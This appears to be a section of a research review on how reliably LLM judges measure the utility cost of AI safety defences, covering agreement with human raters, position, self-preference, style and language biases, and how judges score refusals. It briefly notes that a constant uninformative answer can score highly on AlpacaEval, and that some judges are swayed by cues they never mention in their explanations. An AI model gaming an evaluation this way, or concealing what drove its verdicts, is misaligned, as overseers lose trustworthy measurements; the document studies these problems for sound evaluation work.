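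GPT-4 matched the majority more often than a single person did, but that doesn't make it a better judge of what people want, because individual people are inconsistent and much of their disagreement disappears when several of them vote. When the developers compared GPT-4's most common verdict over four runs with the most common human label, the two still differed on 28.4% of the pairs. They think this overstates the lasting disagreement, since four human labels don't fully settle what most people prefer. Even so, much of the disagreement would probably remain if the judge were run more often.

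The human labels also have weaknesses. The developers noticed that their crowd-workers tended to favour length and lists over factual accuracy, and they point out that 16 people can't represent everyone's preferences.

### Why MT-Bench reports more than 80%

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Papers often cite this figure for judge quality. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions.

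Much of the difference from AlpacaEval comes from ties. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4 and people agreed 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Without ties, the figures rose to 85% and 81%. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. These included cases where GPT-4's choice changed when the answers swapped places, which the researchers counted as ties. The 85% covers only comparisons where both GPT-4 and the person chose one answer over the other. Random guessing would give 50% agreement on these, and 33% when a tie is a third option.

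The annotators and the prompts differed too. Graduate students may judge technical answers more consistently than crowd-workers, and MT-Bench includes maths, coding and reasoning questions, where one answer is often plainly wrong. *HREF* (2024) collected four human preferences for each of 1,752 items in 11 task categories. In one set-up, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 53% to 72% across categories.

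The gap between the models probably matters most for research on defences. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement, excluding ties, rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Their six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. A model and its defended version usually differ much less, so 70% is a better guide to a head-to-head comparison than 85%, unless the defence has ruined many of the answers.

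Human ratings are also an inconsistent standard. *Aya Model* (2024), which presents a multilingual model, reports a second round of human ratings on 100 prompts in each of five languages. The two rounds agreed on 67.4% of the pairs on average. Although the answers were the same in both rounds, Aya's win rate against one model rose from 71% to 83% in Spanish, and its win rate against another fell from 72% to 58% in French. A small human study of a defence could therefore miss a ten-point loss in win rate, or show one when there is none.

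### Agreement on the ranking of models

A judge that often disagrees with people can still rank models much as they do, because averaging hundreds of verdicts partly cancels individual errors. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 after correcting for response length, though the improvement was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

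In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with only 20 top models, and the length-controlled score's correlation with the Arena fell to 0.908. Spearman's formula helps to explain the drop:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of 2.2 places per model (the root mean square of *d*). With 20 models, 0.908 corresponds to 2.5 places. AlpacaEval's typical error was about the same in both analyses, but two places matter more in a list of 20 than in a list of 38.

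A wide range of quality among the models raises the correlation in the same way. Suppose a benchmark's score for each model typically differs by 3 points from the score people would give. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across the models, the Pearson correlation between the benchmark and people is 0.98. If the standard deviation is 6.5 points, the correlation is 0.91, although the benchmark's errors are the same size. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore compatible with errors larger than the two-point changes that defence papers often report.

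It doesn't prove that such changes are wrong, either, because the judge may make similar errors on a model and its defended version, and these would largely cancel in the difference. The rank correlation can't show how often this happens, since none of the 20 models that Li and colleagues used is a defended version of another.

Li and colleagues also object that rank correlation ignores uncertainty. They measure separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap. They also compute an agreement score for the pairs that Chatbot Arena can separate. For each pair, a benchmark gets +1 if it confidently ranks the two models in the same order as the Arena, −1 if it confidently reverses that order, and 0 if it can't separate them.

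| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Separability | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.913 | 22.6% | 26.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.908 | 83.2% | 81.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.941 | 87.4% | 89.1% |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval have almost the same rank correlation, but MT-Bench can confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs. (The article's text gives MT-Bench's agreement score as 22.6%, probably by confusion with its separability.)

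Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard, and several of them also helped create Chatbot Arena. They selected the benchmark's 500 prompts from questions people had asked on Chatbot Arena, which gave it an advantage in a test of agreement with the Arena. The judge compares each answer with one from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, in both orders, and can rate a win as narrow or large.

The correlation also depends heavily on the judge. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard's rank correlation with the Arena fell from 0.942 to 0.770 and its agreement score fell from 89.1% to 66.7%. Claude 3 Opus rarely gave harsh verdicts and was lenient about small mistakes in code and maths. AlpacaEval's published correlation of 0.98 may not hold with a different judge, such as the Llama 3.1 70B that Luo and Han use.

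### Chatbot Arena as the human standard

How much these correlations mean depends on the quality of the Arena votes. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. If the judge has the same weakness, the correlation will be high because the judge and the voters make the same errors. The Arena's operators, however, report that its questions are diverse and that its crowd votes agree well with those of expert raters.

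Zheng and colleagues' data give this argument some indirect support. GPT-4 agreed with Arena voters on 87% of comparisons without ties, and with MT-Bench's labellers, mostly graduate students, on 85%. But the two groups judged different questions, and both could favour the same kinds of answers as GPT-4. Even if voters agree with experts on average, they may still miss a wrong drug dose or a subtle bug.

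Some pairs of models are also too close for the Arena to rank reliably. Its confidence intervals separated only 85.8% of the pairs among the top 20 models. Li and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well each benchmark predicted which of two models would rank higher on the Arena. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Arena-Hard scored 0.07 and length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 0.11. Arena data limited to 20,000 votes scored 0.08, so a modest number of human votes predicted the full ranking about as well as the best automatic benchmark.

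The Arena's main drawback for evaluating a defence is that it ranks different models on whatever people choose to ask. Even a flawless ranking wouldn't show whether people prefer one model's answers with or without the defence.

### How judge errors shrink a difference

Random errors don't simply cancel in a win rate. They also pull it towards 50%. Suppose people would prefer the tested model's answer on a share *p* of the instructions, and the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whichever answer is better. The judge records a win when the model deserved one and the judge was right, or when it deserved a loss and the judge was wrong:

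observed win rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

Subtracting the defended model's win rate from the undefended model's cancels the constant term *e*, so the measured difference is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. If *e* is 0.3, a true fall from 50% to 40% is measured as a fall from 50% to 46%, which is 4 points instead of 10.

Using more instructions narrows the interval around the 4 points but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 10. The shrinkage also makes real losses harder to detect. AlpacaEval can detect a fall of about 5 points head to head in the judge's preferences. At *e* = 0.3, people's preference would have to fall by 12.5 points to produce that.

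A judge's rate of disagreement with human labels can overstate its error rate, *e*, because some of the labels are wrong and can make a correct judge look wrong. GPT-4's 69.2% agreement with the majority of three people would mean *e* = 0.31 only if that majority were always right. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, all are equally hard, and people make mistakes independently. A person who matches the majority of three others 65.7% of the time would then be right about 74% of the time, and the majority of three would be right about 83% of the time. To match that majority on 69.2% of comparisons, GPT-4 would have to be right on about 79%, so *e* would be about 0.21. A 10-point loss would then appear as 5.8 points, instead of the 3.8 points implied by *e* = 0.31.

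Those assumptions favour the judge. If GPT-4 and the crowd-workers both prefer long answers, they sometimes agree when both are wrong, and the true *e* is higher than 0.21. The agreement figure also averages over easy and hard pairs. A judge will rarely err when a defence turns a good answer into gibberish, but may do little better than guess when a defence only rewords a sentence. Researchers who need *e* for a particular defence have to measure it on that defence's answers.

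The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If a judge consistently penalises something the defence introduces, such as a warning at the end of each answer, the measured loss can exceed the true loss.

### How judges of 2025 and 2026 compare with people

Most of the figures above come from judges that developers have since replaced. Newer studies test much stronger judges, often by comparing them with specialists. These studies don't use everyday instructions like AlpacaEval's, so they can't directly update the 69.2% figure, but they show that agreement still depends on the task.

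LLM judges agree most closely with humans when each item has a definite answer. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses an automated rater to check work against pass-or-fail criteria. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and graduate students graded the same answers to factual questions. Both papers report more than 90% agreement between the automated and human grades.

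Agreement is much lower when the judge compares two long pieces of work. *GDPval* (2025) tests models on professional tasks, and its human experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison. A grading model trained for the benchmark agreed with them 66% of the time. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a different group of five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts more often than they agreed with each other, but with only ten pairs, the 95% interval for its agreement rate is wide, from 54% to 80%.

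| Task | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail criteria (*MKA*) | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Factual recall (*Blind Men and the Elephant*) | 90–93% | – |
| Professional work, compared in pairs (*GDPval*) | 66% | 71% |
| Research reports, compared in pairs (*The Alien Space of Science*) | 68% | 58% |

The pairwise figures for these newer judges are no higher than AlpacaEval's from 2023. But the tasks are much harder, and the experts often disagree with each other, which limits how high any judge could score.

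A judge that agrees closely with humans can still mismeasure a small difference between models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked four models in the same order as the human graders but put each model's share of complete answers 0.9 to 2.0 points too high. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.5 points in the human grades and by 2.6 points in its own. If the two models had been a system before and after a defence, the judge would have overstated the loss of utility by more than a point.

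In the largest comparison with specialists, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from three general models and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three judges gave −0.07.

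These values are rough because swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking of only four changes tau by 0.33. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and sent out the survey, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. That could have affected its lead, although physicians without accounts also rated it highest.

The judges in that study gave wider margins than the physicians did, whereas random errors would have narrowed them. A likely reason is that people disagree with each other, while a judge gives nearly the same verdict every time. Suppose that on each question, 60% of physicians prefer the same system's answer. That system's win rate among physicians is 60%, but a judge that agrees with the majority on every question would give it 100%, greatly overstating the margin.

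*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, found a similar pattern in ratings by DeepSeek v4-Pro. The judge's scores correlated with human scores better than human raters' scores correlated with each other. But the judge rated the best models too high and the worst too low, and the paper attributes the strong correlation to this exaggeration. Random errors can therefore make the utility cost measured by a judge smaller than people would report, while the judge's greater uniformity can make it larger. The agreement figure alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

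Studies can also make agreement look higher by asking people to approve a judge's work. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts rated 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. But when they had graded the same answers independently, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the judge's. The judge and the expert scored within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, not far below the 46.7% for two experts. Zheng and colleagues found that a judge can also persuade people who disagree with it. When shown GPT-4 verdicts that differed from their own, people called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

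Low agreement between an LLM judge and crowd-workers on questions of fact may be due to the crowd-workers' mistakes. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses comparisons with known right answers, and found that non-experts who chose one of the two texts made more mistakes than the best judges equipped with checking tools. This explanation does not extend to questions of taste, where the win rate is supposed to measure people's preferences. The paper also found that simply asking GPT-4o to pick the better text worked about as well on many datasets as the more elaborate AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard judges.

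### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small human-labelled sample, mentioned earlier as an alternative to length control, can also undo the shrinkage. In that sample, let *t* be the share of true wins that the judge records as wins, and *f* the share of true losses that it wrongly records as wins. The observed win rate is then *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*, and solving for *p* gives:

corrected win rate = (observed win rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

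If *t* is 0.75 and *f* is 0.35, observed win rates of 55% and 51% are corrected to 50% and 40%, so a measured loss of 4 points becomes 10. The correction fixes the size of the estimate but multiplies its sampling error by 2.5, and uncertainty about *t* and *f* adds further error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimate and can let them differ between groups of answers.

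That flexibility matters because a defence can change how the judge errs. Suppose people like a model's answers equally well before and after a defence, with a true win rate of 50% both times, but the defended answers are drier in style, which lowers *t* from 0.75 to 0.70. The observed rate falls from 55% to 52.5%. A researcher who corrects both rates with the error rates measured on the undefended answers gets 50% and 43.8%, a false loss of about 6 points. The labelled sample therefore has to include answers from both versions of the model.

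How many human labels can a judge save? One common approach starts with the human win rate on the labelled sample and adjusts it for how unusual that sample looks to the judge:

estimate = human rate on the sample + *b* × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate on the sample)

With the best choice of *b* and unlimited judge verdicts, the variance is 1 − *r*² times the variance from the human labels alone, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This is a standard result in sampling theory. For large random samples and yes-or-no verdicts, no method that uses only the verdicts and the labels can reliably achieve a lower variance. If both the judge and people choose each side half the time, *r* is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

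| Agreement between judge and human labels | Correlation *r* | Share of human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 90% |
| 69% | 0.38 | 86% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 51% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 19% |

Estimating a human win rate to within about 3.5 percentage points takes 805 human labels without a judge. Adding a judge that agrees with humans 69% of the time reduces this to about 690. At AlpacaEval's crowd-work prices, that saves roughly 35 dollars, before the cost of running the judge. The savings would be worth far more for expert labels that take an hour each, but at the 66% agreement that *GDPval* reports for such work, a researcher would still need nine-tenths of the labels.

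## Biases of LLM judges, and when they cancel

Many of an LLM judge's errors follow patterns that its error rate doesn't reveal. The judge may favour the answer shown first, text that resembles its own, or a layout with headings and bullet points. If such a bias affects the undefended and defended answers equally, it does little harm to a before-and-after comparison. But if the defence changes the feature that triggers the bias, the bias can make utility appear to fall when it hasn't, or hide a real loss.

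### Position

Position bias means preferring an answer because of its place in the prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asked three judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude v1 favoured the second answer more often than the first, so its earlier preference was partly for the name "Assistant A".

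Soumik considers position bias negligible in newer judges. Five of them compared 50 pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But this test is probably too easy, because the judges of 2023 also declared identical answers a tie, yet their verdicts on merely similar answers changed when the order was swapped. Soumik's other results also suggest that the test misses some position bias. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, GPT-4o declared a tie 4% of the time, or 21% if contradictory verdicts from the two orders also count as ties.

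Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found much worse inconsistency among judges from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. Swapping the order changed the winner for 55.4% of the pairs overall, and for 78.8% when Gemma was the judge.

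Random inconsistency alone can't explain rates this high. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, its two verdicts contradict each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, that probability is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to choosing the first answer about 88% of the time. The judges were compressed versions of models from 2024, so current ones may do better.

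The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, then average the verdicts or count a contradiction as a tie. Randomising the order has the same effect on average. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, so a defence that didn't affect answer quality would have scored about 22% head to head, instead of 50%, if its answers had always come second.

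Balancing the order removes the tilt but can't recover a preference that the judge never expressed. Suppose a judge follows position on a share *λ* of the instructions and content on the rest, where the model deserves to win with probability *p*:

balanced win rate = 0.5*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*p*

Differences therefore shrink, as they do with random errors. Counting contradictions as ties can also discard correct verdicts. This lowered agreement with the correct answer for all five of Soumik's judges on LLMBar, a test where one answer is clearly better but the other looks more attractive. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

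### The judge's own answers and its family's

An LLM judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers more than their quality deserves. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. They didn't conclude that this was bias, because they had little data and couldn't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

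Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better, so a fair judge would choose them too. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting "gold judgments", which stand in for an answer's true quality, from the scores a judge gives its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add that a model that answered a question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may choose its own by guesswork.

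They therefore took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured whether the judge's preference for the worse answer fell. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. The table gives some of their results on AlpacaEval's instructions.

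| Judge | Average preference for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen judge was close to guessing, and its apparent self-preference disappears once the control result is subtracted. The 32B version favoured its own bad answers much less, but over half of that smaller preference depended on its having written them. The 10.4% average is therefore a poor guide to capable judges. Three other language models decided which AlpacaEval answers had lost, so some of those labels may be wrong. If the control answers came from the judge's own model family, the subtraction would also have removed any preference for that family.

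Awuni and colleagues measured family preference directly. An obvious measure is how much more a judge supports its own family than the other families, but they show that this mostly measures quality. In their balanced design, the share of comparisons that judge *j* awards to family *c* comes to:

support(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*_c + *γ*_jc

Here *b* is the overall quality of the family's answers and *γ* is the extra support they get from this judge. Comparing the judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three gives 4/3 × (*b* + *γ*), so a judge can look biased just because its family's answers are good. Comparing its support for its own family with the other three judges' average support for that family gives 4/3 × *γ*, which doesn't depend on answer quality.

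| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The obvious measure showed a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. The corrected measure showed the same bias for both, because Yi's judge rated its own model family as average while the other judges rated that family below average. Adding human labels as a check on quality didn't shrink the effect, but the labels came from only two annotators, who often disagreed.

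Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, the judges assigned each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish familiarity as the cause, since text could be both more predictable and better.

An experiment in which models wrote no text of their own supports the idea that wording matters. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, then rate one another's choices without knowing who had made them. They found no self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly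 everything the same score. However, choosing story ingredients is very different from answering instructions.

Judges still show this bias on ordinary text in late 2026. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from models in their own family by about the same amount. The bias remained in seven of the eight judges when the scoring rubric was removed. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

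In the 2024 comparison by Dubois and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large produced the same ranking as GPT-4 Turbo but different scores. Mistral Large ranked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus above itself, but it gave itself 45.5%, which was 12.8 points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave it. It raised the other three tested models by only 6.9 points on average. Claude 3 Opus gave itself 2.9 points more than GPT-4 Turbo did and the others 5.6 points less on average. Subtracting the average change for the other models roughly suggests that Mistral Large favoured itself by about 6 points and Claude 3 Opus by about 8. GPT-4 Turbo isn't a neutral baseline, since it may favour OpenAI's models, but the comparison shows that judges can agree on a ranking even when their biases are larger than the utility cost of many defences.

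The usual remedy is a judge from a model family that produced neither the tested answers nor the reference, or a panel drawn from several families. A panel also has to be balanced. When one judge on Awuni and colleagues' panel came from the same family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Even a balanced panel still has any bias that all its members share.

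### Formatting and style

Soumik's April 2026 mitigation study uses 375 controlled pairs of answers to isolate different biases. The style test uses 50 questions, each with the same answer written once in Markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type, and once in plain prose. Each of the five judges evaluated every pair in both orders.

The style score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the prose version. It runs from −1 (always prose) to 1 (always Markdown), and 0 means no overall preference. If ties count as half a win, the Markdown version's win rate, as a percentage, is 50 + 50 × the score. The lowest baseline score was 0.10 for GPT-4o, a win rate of 55%, and the highest was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a win rate of 88%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.40.

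The judges' preference for Markdown may reflect easier reading rather than bias. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves and chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other judges 73% to 97%. The human sample is small, with a margin of error of about 13 points, and the two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is well outside that margin.

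The preference also depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for maths and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured prose. Structure may improve technical answers, so some of the preference for Markdown there could be legitimate.

Soumik compared nine ways of running the judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced style bias most consistently, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. At 0.49, Claude still picks Markdown about three times as often as prose if there are no ties.

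A different set-up, which combined reasoning, a five-part rubric and both answer orders, agreed best with people. It raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73, so higher agreement doesn't guarantee a fairer comparison of two versions that differ in style. No set-up reduced every judge's preference for longer answers.

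Soumik recommends converting both answers to the same format before judging them. This removes the effect of Markdown, along with any real benefit it had for the reader. Differences in tone, hedging and vocabulary remain, and the study didn't test those.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that their length regression could include other features, such as the presence of lists. Correcting for these features would probably have the same weaknesses as correcting for length.

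### Language and fluency

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether judges prefer answers in English. They used exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages, and paired a correct answer in one language with a wrong answer in another. The prompt told the judge to ignore the language. They took the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English and subtracted its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A positive result means the judge leans towards English answers whether or not they are right.

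When the question was in English, most of the seven judges tended to prefer the English answer. When the question was in another language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, almost always preferred the English answer, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in several languages, almost always preferred the answer in the question's language.

Judges might prefer text they find predictable, which is usually English. Zhou and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For M-Prometheus, perplexity correlated with preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The language itself explained more, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

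Comparing answers in the same language avoids the judges' direct preference for some languages over others, but the judges were still less accurate in Swahili and Yoruba than in European languages, so a win rate in either is likely to understate a real loss. AlpacaEval's instructions are in English, so this mainly affects researchers who test a defence in several languages. If a defence made a model answer Swahili questions in English, a judge might reward the change even though many users would find the answers less useful.

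### Labels and other irrelevant cues

Judges also react to information about an answer that is unrelated to its quality. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false notes to pairs of answers, such as the date of writing or the author's education, and then swapped the notes. They tested six judges, most of them now old models, on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing.

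When one factual answer was labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, swapping the labels changed at least 30% of GPT-4o's verdicts. On creative writing, it changed at least 71% of Claude 3 Haiku's. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its explanations. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned them in about half of their explanations of the factual pairs, but the dates still swayed their verdicts about as much. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to check for bias.

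Labels can also produce self-preference where none existed. In another part of their experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story ingredients was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the criterion, and the effect was about the same whether or not the label was true.

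AlpacaEval keeps model names out of the judge's prompt, which removes the most obvious cues about which model wrote an answer. The answer itself can still contain such cues. For example, a defence may make a model open with a sentence about being a responsible AI assistant. Researchers have also shown that giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt can get a high AlpacaEval score.

### A bias that mostly cancels

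Suppose the judge comes from the same family as the reference model, as in both versions of AlpacaEval, and favours the reference's answers. An unbiased judge would give the undefended model a win rate of 45% and the defended model 40%. The judge's bias multiplies the reference's odds of winning by 1.5 in both comparisons. These numbers are invented.

| | Deserved win rate | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
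| Undefended | 45.0% | 35.3% |
| Defended | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Loss | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |

Each win rate is wrong by more than 9 points, but the loss between them is wrong by only half a point. The bias doesn't cancel perfectly because the same change in odds moves a win rate by different amounts at different starting points. A researcher could still use these win rates to estimate how much the defence reduces the model's utility, but would be badly misled about how good the model is.

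A judge's bias towards models from its own family also cancels if the defence doesn't change the tested model's style, as with an input filter that passes most requests unchanged.

### A bias that doesn't cancel

Now suppose a defence makes a model write plain prose where it used to write Markdown, on half of the instructions, and leaves the content unchanged. Fine-tuning on plainly written safe answers might do this. If the other half of the answers stay identical and tie, Soumik's style scores give these head-to-head win rates:

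| Judge | Win rate of the prose versions | Head-to-head win rate of the defence | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 31.0% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 32.0% | 18.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 40.0% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 47.5% | 2.5 points |
| Two human annotators | 43% | 46.5% | 3.5 points |

The same harmless change lowers the win rate by 2.5 to 19 points, depending on the judge. Scoring both versions against a third model wouldn't remove the problem, since only the undefended answers would get the full benefit of Markdown.

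This kind of bias can also hide a real loss. Suppose a developer trains a defended model partly on ordinary answers written by a model from the judge's family, and its deserved win rate falls from 45% to 40%. If the judge now favours the defended answers by 6.7 points, the average family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured, the win rate appears to rise to 46.7%. Their figure comes from models of the same family, so the effect could be smaller for a model that only imitates the family. They mention a related problem called preference leakage, where judges overlap with the sources of training data, but didn't test it.

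### How to find the biases that remain

None of these studies compared a model with its own defended version, so researchers have to check for such biases in each new case. Judging every pair in both orders is a good start, because if the defended answer loses both times, position isn't the reason.

The researcher should also compare how often swapping the order changes the verdict for each version. Suppose both versions would beat a third model 70% of the time under an unbiased judge, but the actual judge follows position on 20% of the undefended comparisons and 50% of the defended ones. The formula for position bias then gives balanced win rates of 66% and 60%. The apparent 6-point loss comes entirely from the judge following position more often on the defended comparisons, which the researcher can detect because swapping the order changes 50% of those verdicts and only 20% of the undefended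 ones.

Rescoring the saved answers with a judge from a different model family helps to detect self-preference. In the fine-tuning example, an unrelated judge should find a loss where the related judge found a gain. If the two judges' results differ only in size, the evidence is weaker, because judges also use different scales. A more direct check is to fine-tune another copy of the model on the same ordinary answers without the safety examples. If the related judge also scores that copy higher than the unrelated judge does, the style of the training data is probably responsible.

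Judges from different model families can agree and still be wrong because they share a bias. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, strongly preferred Markdown, so switching between those four would have done little to expose the bias. Shared biases are easier to find by comparing the answers from before and after the defence. The researcher can count headings, bullet points, caveats and stock phrases in each set, and measure how predictable each set is to the judge.

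If a feature has changed, the researcher can remove the difference and judge the answers again. In the Markdown example, converting both versions to plain text would bring the head-to-head win rate back to about 50%. Removing the difference is better than looking only at instructions where the formatting stayed the same, since those may be the ones the defence hardly affected.

To measure how much the judge penalises a caveat by itself, the researcher can add the defended model's usual warning to the undefended model's answers and see how far their win rate falls. The fall doesn't show whether the penalty is justified. If people also find the warning annoying, it is part of the defence's utility cost, and only a sample of human comparisons can show whether they do.

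## How LLM judges score refusals

A defence's most likely effect is to add refusals, so if a judge scores refusals too leniently or too harshly, the bias won't cancel in a before-and-after comparison. The best evidence so far suggests that LLM judges score refusals citing ethics or safety more leniently than users do.

### The same answers, scored by users and by judges

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) uses 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where voters can declare a tie. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs.

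Pasch separated two kinds of refusal. An ethical refusal cites law, morality or safety, as when a model declines to explain how to hack a computer. A technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. Pasch counted an answer as a disclaimer if the model expressed a reservation but still attempted the task. To sort nearly 100,000 answers, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier chose the right category for 88% of a held-out test set, and it found 2,655 ethical refusals and 3,202 technical ones among the answers. Pasch compared users and judges on the same labels, so the classifier's mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap between them.

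| Ethical refusals | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Tied | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Fall in win rate, with statistical controls | 32 points | 12 points | 23 points |

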